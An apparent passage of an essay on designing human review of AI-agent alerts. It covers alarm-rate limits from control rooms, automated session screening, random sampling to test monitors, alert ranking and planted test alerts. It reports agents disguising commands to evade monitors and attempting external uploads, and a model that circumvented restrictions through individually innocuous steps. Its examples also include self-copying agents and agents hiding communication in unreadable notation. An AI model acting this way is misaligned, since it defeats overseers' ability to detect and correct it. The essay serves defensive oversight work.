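| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
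| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed a curve for how they tire. The finding that more escalation can be less safe follows largely from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, so it is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement.

The best rates of 64% to 72% would also be far too high for most oversight teams. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions (66%) either needed approval or should have been blocked, so it made sense to escalate about two-thirds of them. But in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 sessions, only one session in a thousand was dangerous.

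Even the 66% depends on who labels the actions. Turan labelled them personally, then had a language model label them as three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

The model's counts of catches are also too high, because even fresh reviewers miss dangers. If the reviewer in the example caught only 17% of dangers when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch about 0.5 in the top 20 actions instead of 3. Sending fewer alerts would still help, but much less than giving the reviewer a better chance of recognising a danger.

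### What control rooms allow

Industrial plants have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (Energy Institute, 2016) summarises them. When a plant is running normally, less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after something goes wrong, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms. Between 20 and 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator abandon the alarm system. At Milford Haven, 275 alarms in 11 minutes came to about 125 per operator every ten minutes.

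The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar limits. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists its targets as about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and no more than ten in any ten minutes, with the rate above that limit less than 1% of the time.

The guidance gives two reasons for these limits. EEMUA 191 says operators should spend no more than a third of their time on alarms, because they also have a plant to run. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the plant recover before taking the next one. Handling one alarm after another at that rate would fill the whole shift, so the two reasons are compatible only if the operator spends most of each ten minutes waiting for the plant to respond and can do other things meanwhile.

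A person reading an agent's log has no such wait. At one alert per person every ten minutes, the imagined team of three would get 144 alerts in an eight-hour shift, the most they could review if they did nothing else. If they spent a third of their time on alerts, they could review 48.

### How good is the evidence for the limits?

According to Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015), EEMUA 191 is based largely on a 1997 report for HSE. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two researchers, describes later experiments on a pipeline simulator at Louisiana State University. Students responded as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one, but more slowly at 20.

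In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), the researchers then tested professional operators at between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, with each operator running six one-hour scenarios. Operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A backlog built up at the highest rate because 30 alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each. The operators kept up with the more important alarms by giving less time to minor ones.

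*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* calls the industry limits conservative and recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, about ten times the EEMUA target for normal operation. But the participants had no other work to do, so these results show the most an operator could handle, not a comfortable load. An hour is also too short to show what happens over a full shift.

People may ignore alarms even when the rate is near the target. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and injured eight. *Alarm handling* reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which normally came at 300 to 400 a day, or only two or three every ten minutes for the whole control room. The operators may have learned that most of the alarms didn't matter, and limiting the number of alarms doesn't change that.

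How fast alarms arrive may still matter more than the share that are important, at least within limits. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. showed people an alarm every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the alarms were targets. The rate affected how well people detected the targets, but the percentage didn't. All three percentages are low, so this doesn't conflict much with the evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare.

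Oversight teams shouldn't copy the numbers from control rooms, because an operator can often deal with an alarm in 20 seconds, whereas a reviewer may need ten minutes to find out what an agent was doing. The method for setting those numbers is more useful. A team can measure how long a proper review takes, decide how much of the shift to spend on reviews, and divide that time by the length of a review to get the number of alerts a reviewer can handle.

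### Handing over fewer cases as people tire

A fixed limit takes no account of whether a reviewer has just arrived or is in the eighth hour of a shift. Research on "learning to defer" can allow for this. A system in this research decides most cases itself and hands the rest to a human expert. To make as few errors as possible, it should hand over a case *x* at time *t* when

*P(expert is right about x at time t) ≥ P(machine's best answer to x is right)*

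Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that its answer is right, and the expert is right about such cases 90% of the time in the morning but 70% in the evening. The system should send the case to the expert in the morning and decide it alone in the evening.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which cases to hand to a human expert. It estimates the expert's tiredness from the number of cases already handled. The simulated experts improve at first and then decline. For example, one starts at 80% accuracy, rises to 95% and then falls towards 50%. The system learns that each case it hands over will make the expert less reliable later, so it reserves the expert for cases that need one. It was more accurate than earlier systems at the same division of work, even with simulated experts who tired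 in ways it had not encountered before.

People tire at different rates, however. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. It also beat systems that ignored time, though again with simulated experts.

Turan's curve can be checked against a cited study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The radiologists raised more false alarms later in the morning, whereas Turan's tired reviewer lets more danger through. A tired oversight team might therefore stop too many harmless agents instead of too few dangerous ones, and a manager would need to measure both errors to find out which is happening.

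Accuracy is harder to track in oversight than in these simulations, because a team seldom learns whether it was right to dismiss an alert. When Mou and colleagues' system gets no new feedback, it keeps using the last result it received, which could be badly out of date by the end of a shift.

Both systems also try to maximize the number of correct answers, which is the wrong goal when dangers are rare and serious. Suppose a monitor is 98% sure that an action is harmless, and a reviewer is right about such actions 95% of the time. The rule above leaves the decision to the monitor. But if the action could cause a loss of 1,000 units, a 2% chance of harm means an expected loss of 20 units. A ten-minute review that prevented half of that loss would avert 1 unit per minute, twice as much as reviewing the alert about exposed customer records in the earlier example. DeCCaF, a system Turan cites,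 counts misses and false alarms separately and limits how many cases each expert gets, but it assumes that experts don't tire.

Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that adjusts how many security alerts reach the crew according to workload and danger. It would estimate how busy the crew is from signs such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. It would hold back fewer when the submarine was connected to outside networks, which makes it easier to attack. An oversight team could similarly hold back minor alerts during an incident but let more through in the first week of a new model. Conklin and colleagues have no data yet on whether such adjustments improve review.

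### Screening tens of millions of sessions

Automated screening can change a reviewer's load by a factor of thousands, compared with perhaps two or three for adjusting for tiredness. OpenAI uses a model to screen nearly all sessions of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning and the commands they ran, and to send serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Over five months, the model covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

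If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one alert for every 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day. At ten minutes each, one person could review them in a little over an hour a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions, like the one in the 10,000-session example, would have raised about 400,000 alerts over the same period, or 2,700 a day.

Some alerts were about agents that disguised commands to get past monitors or tried to upload files to the public internet, so at least some were worth a person's time. But the small number of alerts doesn't show how many dangers the monitor missed, since a monitor that never raised an alert would save even more time.

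OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice. If a monitor caught every obvious problem but only half of the subtle ones, and employees noticed only the obvious ones, this comparison would show no misses.

The monitor also left out fewer than 0.1% of sessions, mostly ones with unusual or local setups. With 20 million sessions, that could be almost 20,000. Problems may be more common in these sessions because their setups are unusual.

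### A filter can hide new kinds of failure

The main objection to screening is that people see only what the filter was designed to detect or happens to detect anyway. A reviewer who gets seven alerts a day may review all seven well and never learn about a new kind of failure in the sessions the filter didn't flag.

This has already happened with checks before a model's release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not captured. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, and replayed some earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably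 more, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

The replay is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the failures it had found, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The company also wrote that it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned the system to interrupt people less. That is sensible if people get too many false alerts, but each round of tuning could also remove alerts about problems nobody has yet learned to recognise.

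Control rooms have a similar problem. EI describes a company that removed or downgraded alarms on the advice of experienced operators, then had to restore several after a risk assessment showed that the plant's safety depended on them. Operators may also disagree about which alarms are useful. When Atkinson asked operators to rate the same simulated alarms, their agreement was about 0.18 in one exercise and 0.20 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings are unreliable. So a team that removes alerts because one reviewer finds them useless may be acting on an opinion that other reviewers don't share.

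Lowering the monitor's threshold doesn't fully answer the objection. People then see more cases that the monitor rates as slightly suspicious, but it may not rate a new kind of failure as suspicious at all. Using several monitors helps if they miss different kinds of failure. OpenAI runs more than one on each session, including older models, though models from the same company may well share some weaknesses.

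### What a random sample can rule out

A better reply is to have people read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Because the sample is random, the monitor's blind spots can't affect which sessions people see. Conklin and colleagues require this in their proposal. Their system would keep every alert it handled alone for later checking, and would regularly make the operator review a sample.

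If a share *q* of unflagged sessions is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

*(1 − q)^n*

This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of thumb from the earlier example of agents exchanging unreadable messages. The table shows what samples of different sizes can rule out with 95% confidence, again assuming 20 million sessions and ten minutes per review.

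| Unflagged sessions read, with no danger found | Highest rate still plausible | Dangerous sessions that could remain in 20 million | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,000 | 5,000 hours |

Random sampling is therefore good at finding common but unrecognised failures, but nearly useless for finding a single catastrophe. In the example with 10,000 sessions, one dangerous session was among the 9,791 that the monitor didn't flag. A random sample of 300 of those would have about a 3% chance of including it.

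The sample's main purpose is to test the monitor. Suppose the three-person team spends a tenth of its time on this and reads 14 unflagged sessions per shift, or 420 over 30 shifts. If it finds no dangerous sessions, it can rule out a rate above about 0.7%. If it finds two, the best estimate is that about 47 dangerous sessions go unflagged in every 10,000 sessions, five times as many as the monitor catches. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 170, but the team would have good reason to think its monitor was missing a lot.

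Getting this information means opening 14 fewer alerts per shift, which leaves an average of 0.6 more real dangers unopened if the team picks alerts at random. If the team instead drops the 14 lowest alerts in a good ranking, the loss should be much smaller. A team that can't rank its alerts and already leaves many unopened might do better to fix those problems first.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous session they read. If they recognise only half, 300 clean reviews rule out only rates above 2%, rather than 1%. They may well do worse on unflagged sessions than on alerts, because nothing points them to the suspicious part and almost every session is harmless. The team could estimate what share they miss by mixing a few old sessions it knows are dangerous into the ones they review.

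A clean sample also gives little evidence about a model that arrived after the team took it. If the company replaces its main agent halfway through the 30 shifts, only about 210 of the 420 sessions involve the new one, and the rate the team can rule out for it doubles to about 1.4%. The team would learn more about the new agent by taking most of its sample from that agent's sessions for the first few weeks.

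## How should alerts be ranked and shown?

Once a team knows how many alerts its reviewers can handle, it has to decide which alerts to show first and what information to show with each one. Suppose six alerts are waiting. Five come from the earlier ranking example, and the sixth concerns two agents exchanging messages in a notation that nobody on the team can read. The monitor shows them one at a time, in the order of this table.

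| Alert as the monitor words it | What may be happening | Chance it is real | Loss if real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL: rogue agent escaping | An agent is copying itself elsewhere | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| CRITICAL: agents in secret contact | Two agents are planning to escape human control | Unknown | 1,000 |
| SEVERE: potential killer | A user is planning an attack | 0.01 | 400 |
| Warning: storage job 4417 | An agent is deleting backups | 0.05 | 120 |
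| Notice: sharing setting changed | Customer records are public | 0.1 | 50 |
| Notice: credential string found | A password is public | 0.3 | 10 |

If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer with half an hour opens only the first three alerts. This averts 5 units of expected loss, plus any loss averted by reviewing the unreadable messages. Reviewing the other three would have averted 14 units.

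The team can redesign this queue in several steps. Most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Tested on people overseeing AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe consequences plainly | Reviewers can't tell what an action would do | Yes, on 80 volunteers |
| Show alerts side by side, with chance and loss apart | Probability neglect | No, borrowed from surveys and probability puzzles |
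| Have alarms state their confidence | Reviewers ignore alarms that are mostly false | No, borrowed from simulated control rooms |
| Make one entry for each cause | Reviewers do the same work twice | No, the argument is mathematical |
| Rank by expected harm and reversibility | Misallocated concern | No, though developers say they consider both |
| Plant test alerts | Danger comes to seem absent | Only as a way to measure misses |
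| Ask questions before closing a case | Reviewers stop too soon | No, only on AI agents themselves |

### Describing what would happen

A reviewer who reads "CRITICAL: rogue agent escaping" learns how worried to be but very little about what the agent did. A plainer version would be "An agent tried three times to copy its files to a computer outside the company. The firewall blocked two attempts, and the result of the third is unknown." Plain wording can also make a dull alert more striking, as when "Storage job 4417" becomes "An agent is deleting the only backups of the billing database."

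Explaining what an action would do is the best-tested change on the list. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen included this explanation. That screen also gave other facts, which may have helped more than the explanation did. Decisions took about twice as long. The extra time matters to a developer with hundreds of prompts but hardly matters in a ten-minute review.

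The first line of an alert should probably give the consequence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of developers said they skimmed permission requests, and a quarter said they focused on the command or title. Control rooms have had a similar problem. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, criticised industrial alarm systems for focusing on detecting single events, with too little attention to what an alarm means for the operator's task.

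An alert's description shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it describe a theft as routine maintenance.

### Showing how often such alerts are real

People judge dangers better when they see them together, so the next change puts all six alerts on one screen. Stanton et al. cite a similar argument from industry that alarms shown one after another can mask each other. The screen lists the chance that each alert is real and the potential loss in separate columns, so a reviewer can see that the most frightening alert is also the least likely to be real.

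The chance that an alert is real could appear as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "4 in 100 alerts like this were real". Frequencies help most when people have to work out the chance themselves. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, few people could work out from the base rate and the monitor's error rates that about 4% of alerts are real. This is easier to see from the counts of flagged sessions, which are 9 dangerous and about 200 harmless.

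A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of people solved such problems when they saw frequencies, compared with 4% when they saw probabilities, so most people failed with either format. *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 college students, found that frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

A team can avoid the problem by calculating in advance how likely an alert is to be real. The puzzle studies then give little reason to prefer "4%" or "4 in 100", because the people reading the alert don't have to calculate anything. Frequencies still show how many past alerts the estimate is based on. If 4 of 100 past alerts were real, the true rate could be between about 2% and 10%. If 40 of 1,000 were real, it is probably between 3% and 5%.

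The team should also use the same denominator for every chance. Pighin et al. (2023) found that people may choose differently when a chance is written as "1 in X" instead of an equal fraction with larger numbers, such as 1 in 20 instead of 5 in 100. The effect disappeared when one option had a much better expected value. In this queue, the five known chances would be shown as 300, 100, 50, 10 and 1 in 1,000.

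Counts of how many past alerts were real depend on reviewers' verdicts, which can be wrong. If 8 in 100 alerts of some type are real but reviewers recognise only half of those, the screen will show 4 in 100. Reviewers may then take these alerts less seriously and miss more of them, which lowers the displayed figure further. The team would have to re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts to correct for this.

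### Why a coloured matrix can mislead

Many organisations show risks in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell usually has a colour, from green for minor risks to red for serious ones. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second would get a higher severity rating. The matrix therefore ranks the second leak as the greater risk, even though it spills less fuel in total.

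The same thing can happen with AI alerts. Suppose a matrix gives 1 point for a chance below 1%, 2 points for 1% to 10%, and 3 points for anything higher. It also gives 1 point for a loss below 100 units, 2 for 100 to 500, and 3 for more. An alert's score is its chance points multiplied by its loss points. Scores of 1 or 2 are green, 3 or 4 yellow, and 6 or 9 red.

| Alert | Points for chance | Points for loss | Score | Expected loss |
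|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 2 | 2 | 4 (yellow) | 6 |
| Customer records | 2 | 1 | 2 (green) | 5 |
| Possible attack | 2 | 2 | 4 (yellow) | 4 |
| Password | 3 | 1 | 3 (yellow) | 3 |
| Self-copying agent | 1 | 3 | 3 (yellow) | 1 |

The matrix ranks the customer records last, below the self-copying agent, although their expected loss is five times as large. The records are 100 times as likely to be a real problem but get only twice the points for likelihood. The self-copying agent would cause a loss 20 times as large and gets three times the points for severity. Of the ten possible pairs of alerts, the matrix ranks five correctly, three wrongly and two as equal, which is only slightly better than chance.

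Risk matrices do worst when the least likely events cause the largest losses. Rozell (2015), citing Cox, warns in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* that they can then be worse than choosing at random. The alerts in this queue with known chances follow that pattern, since the more harmful the danger, the less likely it is.

Colour adds another problem. Sutherland and Protopopescu found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, especially people who were good with numbers. In this matrix, lowering the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9% turns its alert from yellow to green and reduces expected loss by 0.4 units. Halving the chance of the customer records risk reduces expected loss by 2.5 units, but its alert stays green. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people.

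Better labels make risk matrices somewhat easier to understand. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested several designs on 2,699 people, using imaginary floods. Matrices weren't always better than a short paragraph of text. Each step in likelihood was five times the one before, and people understood the matrices better when the steps were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. But if both scales rise fivefold at each step, the expected harm from two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 25. A team with a queue of six alerts doesn't need a matrix, because it can show the numbers themselves.

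### Alarms that state their confidence

Most monitors calculate a score for each case but show reviewers only whether it passed a threshold. A likelihood alarm instead has several levels, which show how probable a real danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988 on only four people, who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of numbers. They concluded that the alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

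In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The system raised 68 alerts for every student, but some students saw one level of alert, some saw two and some saw three. The students couldn't check a container themselves, so they had to decide from the alert alone whether to repair it.

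With one alert level, 43% of the 68 alerts were real, and students acted on 38. With three levels, 88% of the 16 top alerts were real, as were 50% of the 18 middle ones and 18% of the 34 low ones. Students acted on all of the top alerts, 12 of the middle ones and 1 of the low ones. The table also gives estimated results, which assume that students chose at random within each level.

| Alarm design | Alerts acted on | Faults caught, of 30 | Needless repairs |
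|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two levels | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Three levels | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Top two of the three levels only, if people act on every alert | 34 | 23 | 11 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that extra alert levels reduced needless repairs but made no significant difference to missed faults. Each group had about 15 students, so the researchers could easily have overlooked a moderate improvement.

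The last row of the table suggests a simpler remedy: raising the threshold to drop the weakest alerts. In a follow-up experiment in the same laboratory, people missed the fewest faults with this kind of alarm, even though it sounded for fewer of them, because they trusted it enough to act whenever it sounded.

That result may not carry over to AI oversight, because every fault in the simulated plant mattered equally. A self-copying agent could do 100 times as much harm as a published password, so a team can't safely drop an alert just because it is unlikely to be real. If the screen showed confidence levels without the possible harm, reviewers would also learn to ignore an alert about a self-copying agent.

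Unlike the students, reviewers can usually investigate an alert before they act. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, some students could check the underlying data. They made about equally few mistakes whether or not their alarms showed confidence levels, but those who saw confidence levels got more of their other work done. Showing confidence levels may therefore help oversight teams mainly by saving time.

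### One entry for each cause

The last two alerts in the queue come from the same event. An agent changed the sharing setting on a folder, and there is a 30% chance that anyone on the internet can now open it. The folder contains a password, so the password alert has a 30% chance of being real. It also contains a file that has a one-in-three chance of being real customer records instead of test data, so the records alert has only a 10% chance of being real.

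If the alerts stay separate, a reviewer working in order of expected loss opens the backups, the records, the possible attack and the password. This takes forty minutes and averts 18 units of loss. One look at the agent's log would settle both folder alerts, so they can be combined into one entry. That entry has an expected loss of 8 units, which puts it at the top of the list, and the reviewer averts the same 18 units in thirty minutes.

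Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that when the benefits of different actions are uncertain but correlated, working down a priority list may not select the set of actions that reduces risk most.

Grouping can also hide a danger. If the password alert came from a different agent, closing the combined entry would leave 3 units of expected loss unaddressed. Suppose the ten minutes saved by grouping would avert 1 unit elsewhere. Combining the alerts is then worthwhile only if the chance that they have different causes is below one in three. The original alerts should stay visible inside the group so that a reviewer can separate them again.

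### Putting what can't wait first

Suppose a folder with an expected loss of 8 units has been public for two days. Leaving it for another ten minutes might lose 5% of what a review could save, or 0.4 units. In the same ten minutes, the other agent might delete half of the backups, which have an expected loss of 6 units, for a loss of 3 units. The backups should therefore come first, even though ranking by expected loss would put the folder first.

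Better still, the reviewer can immediately pause the agent and make the folder private. Both steps take about a minute and are easy to undo if the alerts are false. The investigation is then much less urgent.

| New order | Chance, per 1,000 | Loss if real | Expected loss | Step to take while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is deleting the only backups | 50 | 120 | 6 | Pause the agent |
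| A folder with a password and possible customer records may be public | 300 for the password, 100 for the records | 10 and 50 | 8 | Make the folder private |
| A user may be planning an attack | 10 | 400 | 4 | None that is easy to undo |
| An agent may be copying itself elsewhere | 1 (a guess) | 1,000 | 1 | Block its outside connections |
| Two agents are exchanging unreadable messages | No past cases | 1,000 | Unknown | Pause both agents |

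Half an hour of review now averts about 18 units. The original order would do better only if the unreadable messages had more than a 1.3% chance of being dangerous.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. They didn't test the idea, but it fits their survey, in which 77% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. A "can be undone" label would let people relax about harmless deletions, but it could be dangerously wrong if the agent has deleted the backups, because other files it deletes may no longer be recoverable.

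### What if the numbers are guesses?

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is somebody's judgment, because nobody has counted 1,000 alerts about agents copying themselves. A precise number can make a guess look like a measurement, and a reviewer may trust it more than the person who wrote it did.

Showing a range lets the team see how uncertain the estimate is. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10 units, and the alert could belong at either end of the list. The team then only needs to find out whether the chance is above 8 in 1,000, where the alert's expected loss would exceed the folder's. They might be able to do that with a quick check of the firewall log.

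Replacing the numbers with words such as "low" and "severe" wouldn't remove the guesswork, because someone would still have to decide where "low" ends. Reviewers would also no longer see how uncertain that decision was. Rozell recommends combining a simple numerical ranking with plain descriptions and expert judgment, and prefers openly subjective judgment to a scoring system that only looks objective. Gaube and colleagues say that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but that the conditions for it are not yet understood.

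### Planting alerts with known answers

In many airports, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. An oversight team could plant test alerts in the same way. This would show how many dangers reviewers miss, and might also keep them from assuming every alert is harmless.

There is better evidence that planted commands can measure misses than that they can reduce them. Anthropic's test measured, to within about two percentage points, how often people blocked a planted command. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test couldn't show whether seeing one makes people more careful later. In the laboratory searches described earlier, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets but also led to more false alarms.

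The three-person team could use 14 of its 144 daily reviews for planted alerts. This would raise the share of opened alerts that contain a danger, real or planted, from about 4% to 14%, but the team would open 14 fewer real alerts a day. If the team chooses alerts at random and reviewers currently recognise 60% of the dangers they open, planting would help them catch more real dangers only if they then recognised more than about 66%.

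Measuring the miss rate is useful even if reviewers don't improve, but a precise estimate takes time. If reviewers miss 12 of 30 planted alerts, their true miss rate could be from about 25% to 58%. After 300 planted alerts, or about 21 shifts, the same 40% miss rate would narrow the range to between 35% and 46%. The planted alerts also need to resemble real dangers, because if they are all old cases with obvious signs, the team will learn only how well its reviewers recognise such cases.

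A planted alert shouldn't lead to real action. An oversight team would have to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, before anybody shuts down a live system or calls the police about a fictional user.

### Two questions before closing a case

When a reviewer makes the folder private, the case looks finished. Before closing it, the reviewer could write down what else the alert could mean and which steps remain. Considering other meanings might lead them to ask why the agent changed the setting, and listing the remaining steps might remind them to change the password and find out who has already downloaded the records.

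These questions are meant to counter single-action bias and the habit of looking only for more problems of the same type. They might also have helped OpenAI's staff on June 27, 2026, when a hacking test seemed to explain why agents were scanning the network but didn't explain the agents' message board.

The closest available evidence comes from AI agents, not people. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents that operate phone apps respond to permission requests. When an added instruction told the agents to check whether their task required the permission, models that had been too permissive granted far fewer unnecessary permissions. Two of the models still granted most of the necessary permissions, but two others granted fewer of them.

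A longer instruction listed four steps and ended by telling the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary. It almost eliminated unnecessary grants in every model, but it also substantially reduced necessary ones. The instruction seems to have made the agents more restrictive in general, and a checklist for closing cases could make reviewers keep too many open. We don't know whether people would respond like these models.

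The questions also take time. If they take two minutes for every alert, the team can review 120 alerts a day instead of 144 and leaves about one more real alert unopened. Asking them only when an alert turns out to be real would take about 12 minutes a day. But this would miss cases like June 27, when staff accepted an innocent explanation too soon, so the team should probably also ask them whenever it dismisses a severe alert. Reviewers may start pasting in the same answer each time, so a manager could read a few answers to check.

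### Could a calm queue hide an emergency?

A reviewer who would rush to open an alert labelled "rogue agent escaping" may skip the same alert when it is a plain sentence with "1 in 1,000" beside it. Skipping it is the right choice given the figures in this example, but if those figures are wrong, the team has removed a warning that would have made someone look.

People can stay careful when alerts are worded calmly. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who saw fuller descriptions became more cautious. The students in the simulated plant acted on every top-level alarm, which suggests that a strong signal still works when it is rare and usually right. A team could therefore keep sounds and pages for alerts where a delay of minutes would matter, and use plain text for everything else. It could also send a severe test alert in plain wording and measure how long reviewers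 take to open it.

New kinds of failure are harder for any fixed ranking to handle. The alert about unreadable messages has no history, so it has no expected loss to sort by. If the software treats the missing number as zero, the alert stays at the bottom and the team never learns what the messages were. If the software assigns the highest possible loss instead, every unfamiliar alert goes to the top.

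The team could instead reserve one review in ten for alerts of a type it has rarely or never investigated. With a good ranking, this would replace only the 14 least promising reviews of the day. The team would also start a record for each of these types, so the next alert about unreadable messages could show how many earlier ones were dangerous.

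## How should a team share out the watching?

A team with a well-ordered queue still has to decide who reads which alert. Three people on a shift can each take different alerts, or two of them can read the same alert in case one misses something.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the dangers they look at. If two reviewers read the same alert and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a danger is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A third independent reviewer would cut this to 2.7%.

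Each extra reading takes as long as the first but catches fewer new dangers. Of every 100 dangers, the first reader catches 70, the second adds 21 and the third adds about 6. The imagined three-person team has time for 144 reviews and gets 209 alerts, 9 of them real. The table shows what the team would catch if it chose alerts at random.

| Readers per alert | Alerts read | Real dangers among them | Dangers caught |
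|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 72 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 48 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

A team that can't open every alert should therefore usually have its members read different ones. Second readings become worthwhile once the team can rank its alerts. Rereading an alert averts more loss than opening a new one if the first alert's expected loss is more than 3.3 times the new one's (70 ÷ 21). In the reordered queue, a second look at the public folder, with an expected loss of 8 units, would avert about 1.7 units, compared with 0.7 for a first look at the self-copying agent, which has an expected loss of 1.

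### Two people can miss the same danger

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because some dangers are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of dangers and 50% of the harder half, or 30% overall. A pair then misses 1% of the easy dangers and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% in total, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent. If reviewers rely on a summary that leaves out the dangerous command, adding more readers of that summary won't help. In Anthropic's test, people's mistakes overlapped with a machine's, since testers did worst on the commands that the automated check had missed.

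Reviewers who have the same fears may open the same alerts first. If all three find an escaping agent more gripping than a changed sharing setting, they may all read about the agent before anyone looks at the setting.

Breast screening shows roughly how much a second reader adds in practice. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers, who couldn't see the first readers' verdicts, found 82 more but also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. They found one extra cancer for about every 1,200 readings, compared with one for every 161 first readings. If each reader had independently missed 30% of cancers, the second readers should have found about 185 extra cancers, not 82. Either the first readers missed fewer than 30%, or both readers tended to miss the same cancers.

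### Leaving it to the other person

People may also try less hard when someone else is doing the same check, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this on 36 people running a simulated chemical plant. Besides ordering chemicals and changing coolant, participants could check an automated controller's decisions against the raw readings. Some believed they alone were responsible for these checks, while others believed the person beside them was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result counted.

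Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, and people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered an average of 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked at the solo rate. The experiment was small and could have missed a real advantage for pairs, so it is better evidence that people check less when they have a partner than that a second person adds nothing. The controller also never made a mistake, so the results show how much people checked, not how many dangers they missed.

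Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Domeinski and colleagues in which people with a partner also made fewer checks and were more likely to miss failures. People working alone checked so thoroughly that pairs had little room to do better.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulator. An automated aid announced most events but did not announce six that needed a response. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six (31%), with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Two people watching independently, each with that miss rate, would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots pressed the buttons, so a pair was less than two full-time monitors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000)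 also reports that crews did no better than individuals.

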